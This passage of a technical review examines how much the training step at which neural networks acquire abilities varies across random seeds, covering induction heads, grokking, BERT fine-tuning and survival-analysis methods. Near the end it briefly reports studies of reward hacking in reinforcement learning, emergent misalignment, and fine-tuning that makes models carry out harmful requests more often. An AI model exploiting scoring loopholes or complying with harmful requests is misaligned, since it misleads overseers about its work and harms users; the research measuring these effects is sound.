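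This means that the spread in T for a single prompt may overstate how much the underlying ability varies. Suppose the transition time for seed *i* on prompt *j* is

Tᵢⱼ = Cᵢ + Dᵢⱼ

where Cᵢ is the time at which the network learns the general procedure and Dᵢⱼ is the further delay before it applies the procedure to that prompt. If the two are independent, the variance for a single prompt is the sum of their variances. If both had a standard deviation of 5,000 steps, the measured spread would be about 7,100 steps, 41% more than that of the procedure itself. Someone who cares about one particular prompt faces the full spread. For a benchmark with hundreds of prompts, the individual delays largely average out, and only the variation they share across a run remains.

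Baherwani and colleagues say that their findings also hold for several prompts, but they don't split the variance in this way. Anyone could do so by running more prompts on the released checkpoints. If the transitions for different prompts tend to come early or late together in a run, the seed mainly affects the general procedure. If their timing varies independently, much of the apparent randomness comes from the choice of prompt.

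The same distinction could explain why in-context repetition and copying behave so differently. An induction head could in principle solve both, since both require finding an earlier match and copying what followed. If that circuit forms early in nearly every run, copying must appear late because the prompt also requires something else, such as choosing the right match among several or overriding a competing prediction.

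### Punctual stages in the same family of models

Van der Wal and colleagues, who released the ten-seed Pythia runs, found that training was largely consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. At 160 million parameters, the late stage changes they identified happened at very similar times across seeds. Of the last three changes, the timing of the earliest varied by at most 9% between seeds, and that of the latest by less than 2%.

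This is compatible with the wide variation in copying, because the stages come from statistics such as the size and variance of all the weights, which barely change when a few heads learn a new attention pattern. All seeds also follow the same learning-rate schedule, which affects every weight at the same steps, so some of the agreement in late stage changes may come from the schedule and not from what the networks have learned. Consistent timing of these stages is therefore poor evidence that any particular ability will appear at a similar step in each run.

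### Why some abilities arrive on time

Induction heads may form at similar times across seeds partly because ordinary text constantly provides examples to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues note that a text of 1,024 tokens almost always contains at least one repeated pair of tokens. Induction heads never formed in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where more than 95% of sequences contained no repeated pair. Text that requires indirect object identification is presumably much rarer in the training data.

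In the simplest model of a plateau, a lower frequency lengthens the wait without changing the CV. If a useful pattern is ten times rarer, it contributes about a tenth as much to the gradient, so the mean and standard deviation of T both become ten times larger. At a CV of 10%, an ability that appears around step 1,000 has a standard deviation of 100 steps, and one that appears around step 50,000 has a standard deviation of 5,000. The second would look much more random on a plot against training steps, and training would be more likely to end before it appeared. But a lower frequency alone would not scatter the appearance of copying throughout training, since a CV of 10% keeps nearly all seeds within about 20% of the mean.

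Aoyama and colleagues selected texts to vary the share of training sequences that contain a repeated pair. More repetition made the induction score rise more steeply, but the change in when the rise began was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). In artificial data, they separately varied how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it. Both determined whether induction heads formed, and reliability mattered more. When the network could use induction on 10% of tokens, the heads failed to form only when the prediction was right 20% of the time or less.

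A second advantage of induction may be that many heads could learn it, which would also help explain the effect of model size. Pythia has 48 heads at 70 million parameters and 384 at 410 million. If the heads learned independently and any one were enough, going from 48 to 384 candidates in the single-neuron model with 10,000 inputs would shorten the median time by about 8% and narrow the 5–95% range by about a third.

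These effects are too small to explain the results on copying. Even with 48 independent candidates, the 5–95% range is only about 18% of the median, yet some small models learned to copy at widely different times and others never did. Either the heads are not interchangeable, for example because copying requires several of them at once, or larger models also learn each attention pattern faster.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the role of attention heads on artificial tasks. In one, each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits, much like the sparse parity task, and a one-layer network learns the output bits one at a time in sudden jumps. More heads reduced the final loss, even when each head had only one dimension. More layers did not help, and networks with eight or twelve layers failed to solve the task within 10,000 steps. The number of parameters alone therefore can't explain why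 larger models learn faster. They suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, but they did not measure how the number of heads changes the spread between seeds.

The difficulty of the attention pattern has the clearest experimental support. In another artificial task, each cell in a row depends on its own previous value and those of its neighbors. The rule is no more complex in longer rows, but the network has to find the relevant cells among more irrelevant ones. The plateau lengthened as the rows grew, and with rows of 512 cells no network made progress within 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

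Olsson and colleagues similarly made induction easier by changing the architecture so that each head could match the current token against the previous one without help from a head in an earlier layer. Two-layer models made the transition earlier, and even one-layer models learned to use induction. This fits the view that the transition is usually delayed partly because two heads in different layers must develop together.

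Longer contexts can also make a transition happen earlier, as in Aoyama and colleagues' models, where induction heads formed in fewer steps. Longer sequences contain more distractors, which make learning harder, but in natural text they also contain more repetitions, and each step processes more tokens, so the model sees more examples per step. Which effect is larger depends on the data. If an ability requires a rare pattern in a long text, both the difficulty and the rarity would delay the transition.

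Changing the starting weights can also shift the timing. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with four seeds and tested them every ten steps. Some of the models trained on artificial data, either nested brackets or patterns from cellular automata, before training on ordinary text. In-context repetition tended to emerge earlier in these models, even after counting the additional tokens, but pattern completion did not consistently benefit. Copying did not emerge in any of the runs within 5,000 steps. The researchers think this may be because their training text differed from the original Pythia data.

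These experiments explain average delays better than the spread between seeds. In the artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues observed that runs with different seeds learn the output bits in different orders and at different times, but their main comparisons average the loss over three seeds. Training with thirty or more seeds at several frequencies, with the attention pattern unchanged, would show whether rarity lengthens all transition times by the same factor or also raises the CV. Repeating this with different numbers of heads would test whether having more candidate heads makes the timing more predictable.

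## Runs that succeed and runs that fail within the same training budget

Some small Pythia models had not learned to copy by the end of training, although models of the same size with other seeds had. A low final score doesn't show whether such a run needed more training or would never have learned to copy.

### How a spread in time becomes a split in scores

If a network's score jumps from 0 to 1 at its transition and stays there, the share of seeds that succeed within a budget of B steps is

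P(success) = P(T ≤ B)

As an example, let ln T be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the median of T be 100,000 steps. If training stops after 143,000 steps, as it does in Pythia, the share of successes is

Φ( ln(143,000 / 100,000) / 0.5 ) = Φ(0.715) ≈ 76%

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other 24% of runs fail. A run gets an intermediate score only if training stops in the middle of its climb. If the climb takes 1,000 steps, this happens to about 0.4% of runs. The transition times have a single peak, but the final scores have two.

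A wide spread in T makes such splits common. In this example, the success rate is between 5% and 95% for every budget from 44,000 to 228,000 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.1, which is close to the estimate for induction heads, that range shrinks to 85,000 to 118,000 steps.

A mean and standard deviation can show that runs split into two groups, even without a histogram. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for 50,000 steps, with 25 combinations of data split and initialization. Eight runs exceeded 95% test accuracy. Across all 25, the mean final accuracy was 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. That is close to the maximum of about 51 points possible for 25 scores with that mean, so most of the scores must lie near 0% or 100%.

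The success rate equals P(T ≤ B) only if networks keep what they have learned. All 25 of Hampton and colleagues' two-layer networks passed 95% at some point, but 22 fell to 95% or lower at one or more later checkpoints, and two were below it at the end. They also tested a modified network that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. All 25 two-layer runs of this version also passed the threshold, much earlier on average, but only 20 finished above it. A low final score can therefore come from a run that learned the ability and then lost it, so researchers should record when each run first crosses the threshold as well as its final score.

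### Late or never

Medical statisticians use mixture cure models when some patients will never have the event under study, such as a relapse. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, write the probability of an event by time *t* as

F(t) = p · Fᵤ(t)

Here *p* is the share of patients who can have the event, and Fᵤ is the distribution of event times among them. For training runs, *p* is the share of seeds that would eventually make the transition. Final scores give only the product p · Fᵤ(B), where B is the training budget. A success rate of 76% could mean that all seeds would eventually learn and 76% have done so within the budget, or that only 76% can ever learn and all of them already have.

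The transition times of the successful runs can help show whether the failed runs would eventually have learned, but they often aren't enough to settle it. Hampton and colleagues' eight successes came after 37,350 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 7,873. The table compares these results with two models chosen to match them. In the model without permanent failures, the transition time T is lognormal, with a median of 63,000 steps and a standard deviation of 0.5 in ln T. In the other model, 64% of seeds never learn and the rest take 39,000 ± 9,000 steps.

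| | Observed | All seeds learn eventually | 64% never learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by 50,000 steps | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Mean T of successful runs | 37,350 | 37,300 | 37,100 |
| Standard deviation of T among them | 7,873 | 8,500 | 7,500 |
| Success by 100,000 steps | Not measured | 82% | 36% |

With eight successes, the first three rows can't distinguish between these models, but training for another 50,000 steps probably would. Hampton and colleagues treat the unfinished runs as censored and also report the mean of min(T, 50,000), which is 45,952 steps. This is a lower bound on the mean transition time, whether the failed runs are late or permanently stuck.

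Continuing only the failed runs takes fairly little extra compute. In the example with 76% successes, doubling the budget for the other 24% would add less than a quarter to the total. If those runs were merely late, about 93% of them would make the transition in the additional steps. If none of 24 failed runs did, the 95% interval for the share of such runs that would transition in that time would be 0% to 14%. That result wouldn't rule out much later transitions.

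Without continued training, the only evidence that a run has failed permanently is a plateau in the survival curve, which plots the share of runs that have not yet made the transition. If the curve levels off above zero long before the budget runs out, the remaining runs may never succeed. Yuen and Musta point out that judging such a plateau by eye can overestimate the share that will never have the event. They consider follow-up long enough if, of the patients who would eventually have the event, less than, say, 1% would have it after the study ends. Their test checks whether events have become rare enough by then, and it assumes that they don't become more frequent again.

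Meeting this standard takes many seeds. Suppose the budget is 143,000 steps, 76% of runs succeed, and practically no transition could come after step 286,000. By a rough calculation, it would take about 1,300 seeds, with no transition in any of them during the last 43,000 steps, to meet the 1% criterion. *No cure for cure models* warns more generally that the tail of a survival curve is the hardest part to estimate, because few subjects may remain under observation. Training runs at least don't drop out early as patients do, so every run that hasn't had its transition is still under observation when the budget ends.

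A plateau in the survival curve could also come from the learning rate schedule alone. Many training runs lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, from its maximum to near zero at the end. If progress in each step is proportional to the learning rate, the last quarter of the steps contributes only 2.5% of the total progress, and the last tenth less than 0.2%. Transitions then become rare towards the end of training even if every failed run is merely late. Continuing such a run requires raising the learning rate again, and a new run with a longer schedule will differ from the original well before it reaches the original budget.

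Ootani's timing results suggest that some failed runs were not just slow. The ten measured transition times imply a median near epoch 500 and a standard deviation of ln T of about 0.28. A log-normal distribution with these values would leave about 0.1% of runs unfinished at epoch 1,200, the lower end of Ootani's usual budget. Yet 14 of 100 seeds failed on the CPU at the same weight decay. Either the distribution has a much heavier late tail than ten seeds could show, or some networks were stuck in a state from which they would not generalize.

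### Hundreds of seeds at many sizes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied how such splits change with model size. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on two tasks and tested them on longer sequences than any in the training data. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. It trains on lengths of up to 30 and is tested at 60. In the addition task, it writes the digits of the sum in reverse order, with markers that help it match up the digits. The maximum length is 35 in training and 40 in the test.

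The addition experiments varied the width of a six-layer network from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, the depth of an eight-head network from 1 to 12 layers. At the smallest sizes, the network failed on the longer sums with every seed. With at least two heads or three layers, the scores formed two separate peaks, one for failed runs and one for successful runs. The successful peak appeared abruptly, at sizes where most seeds still failed, and the share of runs in it then grew gradually with network size.

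Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which the high peak appears as the minimum capacity that the task requires. In the clearest case, counting with a single layer, every seed failed at length 60 regardless of width, although all were nearly perfect at length 30. A network that cannot represent the general solution will never find it, however long it trains. But capacity can't explain why some seeds fail at a larger size, since other seeds of the same size found the solution.

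Late transitions could explain that division. If larger networks learn faster, the success rate rises with size because more runs transition within the budget. Success becomes more common than failure at the size where the median of T equals the budget. Under this explanation, a longer budget would move the jump to smaller networks. In the log-normal example, the median of T has to fall by a factor of 5.2 for the success rate to rise from 5% to 95%.

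Zhao and colleagues stopped the counting runs at 10,000 steps and the addition runs at 30,000, using a cosine schedule for both, and did not train any failed run further. The seeds had divided into two groups by the end of training, but it is not known whether the failed runs would have succeeded with more training.

### Smooth curves and jumps from the same networks

Plotting one run per size can produce either a jump or a fairly smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this by following the same seed number across sizes and picking out the most extreme curves. They use two measures from earlier work, both of which start from the range of scores *I*, the difference between the highest and lowest score (with a minus sign if the highest comes at a smaller size):

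linearity = I / √(mean of squared changes)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of squared changes)

Each change is the difference in accuracy between neighboring sizes. If accuracy rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, linearity and breakthroughness are both 4. If three changes are 0.01 and one is 0.97, linearity falls to about 2 and breakthroughness rises to 100, because the single large change does not affect the median.

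Zhao and colleagues note that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each single-seed curve is therefore a fresh random draw at every size, and the seed number itself has no lasting effect on the curve's shape. Suppose the success rates at five sizes are 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and each success scores 1 and each failure 0. Then 80% of single-seed curves would have a single jump and no fall, with the jump at varying sizes, and 20% would rise, fall and rise again. Smoother curves require scores among successful runs and among failed runs to change with size as well.

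When Zhao and colleagues increased the width at a fixed depth on the counting task, mean accuracy fell over part of the range before rising again. The probability of success, defined here as accuracy above 50%, also fell and recovered, but mean accuracy among successful runs kept improving. An average over all seeds could hide that improvement and suggest that wider networks count worse. All widths had the same learning rate and the same 10,000 steps, so the intermediate widths might just have needed longer. Continuing the failed runs would test this too.

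### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a network has an independent 90% chance of getting each digit of a 40-digit sum right, it will get only 1.5% of such sums completely right. At 99% per digit, it will get 67% right. A modest improvement in per-digit accuracy therefore looks like a sudden gain.

To avoid this effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure: the highest loss on any single token in each test sequence, averaged over all sequences. The addition networks still formed two groups. In the counting task the failed runs were more spread out, but they still formed a visible bump in the cases where the accuracies split most clearly. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the split in these tasks. However, a network that transitions late also has a high loss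 until it does, so a split in the loss could equally come from late runs or permanent failures.

The same question arises in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with larger language models. Training these from scratch with many seeds would have taken too much compute, so they took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions. The main text gives 80 random resets per mixture, but an appendix gives only 20 for at least some of these experiments.

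Before the reset, the smaller model had scored 39.5%. With 5% MMLU data, most of the smaller models scored near 0% because they didn't produce answers in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% while another reached 25% (the score from guessing) or more. With more than 20%, all seeds scored around or above 25%. The distribution of losses across seeds also had two peaks in the 10% mixture, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The split is thus mainly between models that relearned the answer format and models that did not.

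With 10% MMLU data, the larger model relearned the format with every seed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five epochs and the smaller model for only two. If the smaller model's failed runs were just late, more epochs alone might have made them succeed. A higher share of MMLU data also gives a model more practice in the same number of epochs. Training the smaller model for five epochs on the 10% mixture would separate the effect of size from that of training time. Failed BERT fine-tuning runs raise a similar problem.

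### Different solutions from the same data

Failure is more likely to be permanent when a network has learned a different rule that fits its training data equally well. This can happen in Zhao and colleagues' third type of task, in which the network turns statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one give the same result here, as they do for every question example in training. The test uses only sentences for which the two rules differ, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary verb is wrong. A network scores about 100% if it has learned to move the main auxiliary verb and about 0% if it always moves the first one.

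Even here, a score of 0% doesn't prove that the network will keep the wrong rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) proposes that networks can learn rules based on sentence structure long after their performance on ordinary validation data has stopped improving. According to *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), earlier work found that transformers followed word order instead, but they began to use sentence structure when researchers trained them for much longer. Some of the apparent failures were therefore late transitions.

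One experiment used training data that fit two different solutions. A group, in mathematics, is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as addition modulo 113. The experimenters chose two groups of 120 elements whose multiplication tables agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs, or 55%, and trained networks on exactly those pairs. Of 100 networks that differed only in their initialization, about 4% learned one group, about 6% learned the other, and about 90% only memorized the training pairs.

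If these networks were tested only on the first group, about 96 would count as failures. On the pairs where the tables disagree, a network that has learned the second group always gives the wrong answer for the first, and a memorizing network has not learned what to answer, so both can score near zero. Testing for both groups would distinguish them without further training.

With 100 networks, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. A larger experiment used 10,000 networks, trained on two groups with 24 elements each. One group emerged in 6.5% of runs and the other in 0.5%, so networks can learn one solution much more often than another even when both fit the data perfectly. Again, most networks (93%) learned neither.

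The experimenters also checked whether the networks' answers changed between epochs 2,500 and 3,000, near the end of training. Networks that had learned either group no longer changed any answers. Many that had learned neither had also stopped changing, but others kept changing their answers to pairs outside the training set. These are better candidates for a late transition, although they may never learn a correct rule.

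A separate test showed that networks can partly lose a group after learning it. The experimenters first trained networks on random samples from the whole table of one group, which reliably taught them that group, and then continued training on only the ambiguous pairs. About 7% of the networks partly lost the group, and a few of these later recovered it. When the experimenters swapped the two groups, 8% of the networks partly lost the group they had learned.

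A survival model for one of the groups should treat learning the other as a competing outcome. Ordinary censoring would be wrong here because it assumes that a run that leaves the analysis is as likely to transition later as the runs that remain. A network that has learned the second group is probably much less likely to learn the first, so treating it as censored would overestimate how many seeds eventually learn the first group. The memorizing networks remain in the analysis until training ends, and only longer training could show how many of them would have learned a group later.

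## Fine-tuning one pretrained model with different seeds

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, usually for one task. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, but the seed still determines the order of the training examples and which units dropout switches off at each step. For classification, the model also gets a new output layer with random starting weights. In the larger version of BERT, this layer has 2,048 of the 340 million parameters. Many recent experiments use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices, some of them with random starting values. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so the examples also depend on chance.

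### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed in the starting weights of the output layer and in the order of the examples. After three epochs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new pairs from the same source. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

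McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts for judging whether one sentence implies another. The first is to accept any sentence made from the original's words, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second is to accept any unbroken string of words from the original, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The third is to accept any complete clause from the original, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

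For each shortcut, HANS has some pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and others where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Shortcut | Range when the shortcut is right | Range when it is wrong | Mean when it is wrong | Standard deviation when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 93–98% | 5–55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Unbroken string | 98–100% | 1–14% | 5% | 2 points |
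| Complete clause | 96–100% | 3–24% | 13% | 4 points |

The differences are even larger for some individual sentence types. When the second sentence swaps subject and object, as in the doctor and lawyer example, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. When the first sentence contains a prepositional phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. On passive sentences, none of the 100 models got more than 4% correct.

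Many models must have scored between 5% and 55% on the same-words pairs, rather than falling into two groups as in Zhao and colleagues' addition task. If every model had scored either 5% or 55%, a mean of 28% would imply a standard deviation of about 25 points, twice the measured one.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a model reaches. Alternatively, the models may have been moving towards the same solution and reached different points by the time training stopped.

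### Scores that fluctuate during training

*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tracked BERT's scores during fine-tuning with ten seeds. Accuracy on MNLI rose along nearly the same smooth curve in every run. Accuracy on HANS and on a numerical reasoning test fluctuated throughout training, and on the numerical test two neighboring checkpoints of one run could have very different scores. A final score on such a test therefore depends partly on when training stops. The first crossing of a threshold would be a similarly unreliable measure of T.

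They trace these fluctuations to correlations between test examples. Let cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of accuracy over *n* examples is then

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) · [ Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) ]

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and half of all runs get each one right. If the errors are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs. If the errors on every pair of examples have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 16 points. Many HANS examples share a grammatical structure, so runs that handle that structure differently give different answers on many examples. Zhou, Nie and colleagues found that covariances between examples contribute far more to the instability than the variances of single examples.

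### Differences that come from the test set

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most variation between runs in ordinary test scores is an accident of which examples are in the test set. The argument uses the same decomposition. The variances of single examples would average out over an unlimited supply of test data, so subtracting them leaves an estimate of how much the models really differ:

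σ² ≈ n/(n − 1) · [ Var(accuracy) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) ]

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times for 64 epochs each. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test data was only 0.03 points. Seeds that gave high accuracy on one half of the test images gave almost no better than average accuracy on the other half.

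The small differences on MNLI fit this explanation. Jordan proves that the variance of the test error is at least the error rate divided by the product of the number of test examples and the number of labels. The proof assumes that if, for example, 30% of runs give certain examples a particular label, that label is correct for about 30% of those examples. With 16% errors, 9,815 examples and three labels, the standard deviation should be at least 0.23 points. The range of 100 normally distributed scores averages five standard deviations, so McCoy and colleagues' range of 1.2 points suggests a standard deviation of 0.24. Their models may therefore have been almost equally good at MNLI.

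Independent errors can't explain the results on HANS. They would produce a standard deviation of 12 points only if the same-words category had fewer than 20 examples, and it has thousands. Jordan also doesn't apply this explanation to shifted test data, which differ systematically from the training data. Among 1,000 image classifiers trained on the ImageNet dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.07 points on ordinary test images. Accuracy on three shifted test sets had at least six times as much variance.

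Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned both versions 1,000 times on MRPC, a small dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller version's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test data. The larger version's standard deviation was 2.24 points and would fall only to 2.08, so its runs really did differ in quality.

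### The new layer, the data order and failed runs

Dodge and colleagues used the larger version for their grid of initializations and data orders. On a small entailment dataset, neither seed alone accounted for more than about a tenth of the variance in final scores. On their largest dataset, 67,000 sentences from movie reviews, the data order accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance and the initialization for almost none, although the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset offers more examples to reorder and more steps in which to move away from the starting weights.

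The initialization still had some effect of its own. One of the starting output layers had the best average score on two datasets, the second best on a third and the third best on the fourth. If the rankings on different datasets were unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 15 layers used on all four would do this well would be about 0.2%.

Much of the spread on the small datasets comes from failed runs, which score about as well as a model that always predicts the most common label. Dodge and colleagues could often recognize these runs early. On a test of grammatical acceptability, they could have stopped the failing runs halfway through the first of three epochs.

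That doesn't show whether the failed runs would have succeeded with more training. According to Jordan, Mosbach and colleagues recommend several remedies, including training longer with a smaller learning rate. If this works, some failed runs may have needed more time, but the smaller learning rate could also have prevented the failure. Dodge and colleagues released the training loss at every step and at least 30 validation scores for each of their 2,100 runs. These data would be enough to compare transition times across initializations and data orders.

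### Same or different

In one vision experiment, the fine-tuned models fell into two groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. A transformer fine-tuned only on outlines of random squiggles reached nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of objects with four of five seeds, but did substantially worse on all three with the fifth. Another network, fine-tuned on handwritten characters, generalized well with three seeds and much less well with the other two.

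Tartaglini and colleagues say that only the batching was random, so they attribute the split to data order. However, they also added a new output layer to each model, and such layers normally start with random weights. If these weights differed between runs, they could also have contributed to the split.

Each run lasted 70 epochs, or 3,500 steps. Tartaglini and colleagues report that the transformers seemed to learn the relation within the first few epochs. The one failed run therefore trained for many times longer than a typical successful run needed, so a slightly late transition is unlikely to explain the failure. A very late transition could still explain it, since the learning rate fell during training. With one failure in five runs, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 1% to 72%.

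### Newer language models

Some benchmarks are much more sensitive to the seed than others. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on a task of recognizing duplicate questions to 18.2 points on an entailment task. The paper calls this measure a variance, but its formula includes a square root.

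The entailment result probably comes from failed runs. The mean score was 69.6%. Two runs at 47% and three at 84.5% would give this mean and almost exactly the reported standard deviation of 18 points. A model that always gives the less common of the two labels scores 47% on this task. On another benchmark's version of the same task, the five runs averaged 84%. If so, the standard deviation mostly reflects how often runs fail and provides little information about a typical successful run.

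Seeds can also affect how safely a model behaves. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned language models on ordinary questions and answers, after which the models carried out harmful requests more often. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% to 82% of 440 such requests after four epochs, across five seeds.

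Part of this gap comes from randomness in the models' responses during the test. With 440 requests, this randomness alone could produce an average gap of up to about 4.6 points between the highest and lowest of five scores. The 9-point gap is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. The fine-tuning seed probably has some effect on harmfulness, but 9 points likely overstates it.

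Fraser and colleagues saved one checkpoint per epoch, or about every 229 steps. In some of their models, harmfulness had already reached its raised level by the first checkpoint, so the checkpoints don't show when during the first epoch it rose.

### From final scores to transition times

A wide spread in final scores is compatible with almost any spread in timing. Suppose that all runs follow the same learning curve *g*, shifted by their transition times, so that a run's final score is g(B − T) when training stops after B steps. For small differences in T,

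SD(score) ≈ g′ · SD(T)

where g′ is the slope of the curve at the point where training stops. If accuracy on the same-words pairs climbs by 50 points over a tenth of training, a standard deviation of 12 points requires a standard deviation in T of only 2.4% of the training length. If training stops after every run has finished climbing, the slope is zero and the scores are identical, however much T varied.

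Runs can also change at the same step and then settle at different levels, for example because they have learned different rules. The final scores then vary widely even though T is the same in every run. Most fine-tuning studies report only final scores, so they show that seeds can lead to different outcomes but not how much the timing varies.

Jordan's image classifiers show how longer training can hide differences between runs. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points among runs trained for 4 epochs, 16 times that among runs trained for 64. Runs that progress at different speeds and end at the same accuracy would produce this pattern. The comparison doesn't measure timing directly, because the learning rate also fell to zero much sooner in the short runs.

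### Following misalignment and reward hacking step by step

Some recent fine-tuning studies track emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that an abrupt change inside the model accompanied its onset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment in which no such internal change reliably predicted the onset. The gradients and LoRA weights did shift suddenly, but these shifts were inconsistent across training phases and often didn't coincide with a change in behavior. Without a reproducible transition, the measured onset could depend heavily on the test questions and the threshold.

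In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to look for alternative solutions. None of their strong runs was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. This differs from the BERT results, where models with nearly equal MNLI scores behaved very differently on HANS. Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which is the same for all seeds. Neither result shows how much onset times vary across seeds.

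Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, directly measured the timing of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring instead of solving the task. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems whose scoring had loopholes. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. The dataset has 325 runs under 33 training set-ups, including ten seeds for each of eight set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. They recorded behavior at every step, so gaps between checkpoints add no uncertainty to the onset time.

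The onset varied considerably between repeated runs. As a baseline for a forecasting method, Deng and colleagues split the ten runs of each set-up in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other, with an average error of 23.5%. If ln T is normally distributed, the median of five runs has about 54% of the standard deviation of a single run, so this error implies a standard deviation of about 0.38 for ln T. That corresponds to a CV of roughly 40%, compared with about 10% for induction heads and 8% for Kataria's grokking networks. The true CV may be somewhat higher, because Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for runs that never reach the threshold.

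The onset may vary partly because the model has to produce a hack by chance before training can reinforce it. The runs averaged about 257 attempts per step, so if one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, one appears only about every four steps. Each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely, so a few chance hacks early in training could shift the onset considerably, as early noise does in the simple models of plateaus.

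The onset of hacking depends on more than how often the model hacks before training. One model that initially hacked more often than another took longer to reach the threshold. For the same starting model, the onset also changed with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. These settings presumably affect how fast hacking spreads once it has begun, so a model with few early hacks can still reach the threshold first.

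## Whether timing variance limits the forecast for a single run

Runs with identical settings make their transitions at different steps. A forecaster who knows only the settings, such as the architecture, the learning rate and the amount of data, can't tell these runs apart and has to give the same answer for all of them. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) raises this point about Aoyama and colleagues' law for induction heads, which gives a single time for each configuration. If the forecast is *c*, its squared error, averaged over runs, is

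E[(T − c)²] = Var(T) + (E[T] − c)²

where E stands for the average over runs. The last term is zero if *c* is the mean of T and positive otherwise. The average squared error of a forecast from settings alone therefore can't be smaller than the variance of T.

The argument is valid, and the measured spreads leave little doubt about its premises, but it doesn't show that transitions are unpredictable. The limit applies to an average over runs, so the forecast for a single run can still be exactly right by luck. A forecaster who knows the distribution of T can also give an interval that contains the transition in 95% of runs, with a width determined by the variance.

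Timing variance also limits how low the mean absolute percentage error can be. This measure, which studies of forecasts often report, is the average distance between forecast and outcome as a percentage of the outcome. If ln T is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no constant forecast can bring this error below 2Φ(σ) − 1, which is about 0.8σ for small σ. The limit is 6.4% at a CV of 8% and 16% at a CV of 20%.

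### How information lowers the floor

A forecaster may know more than the settings. Let I stand for everything the forecaster knows about a run. The best forecast is then the mean of T among runs that share this information, and no forecast based on I can have an average squared error below

E[Var(T | I)]

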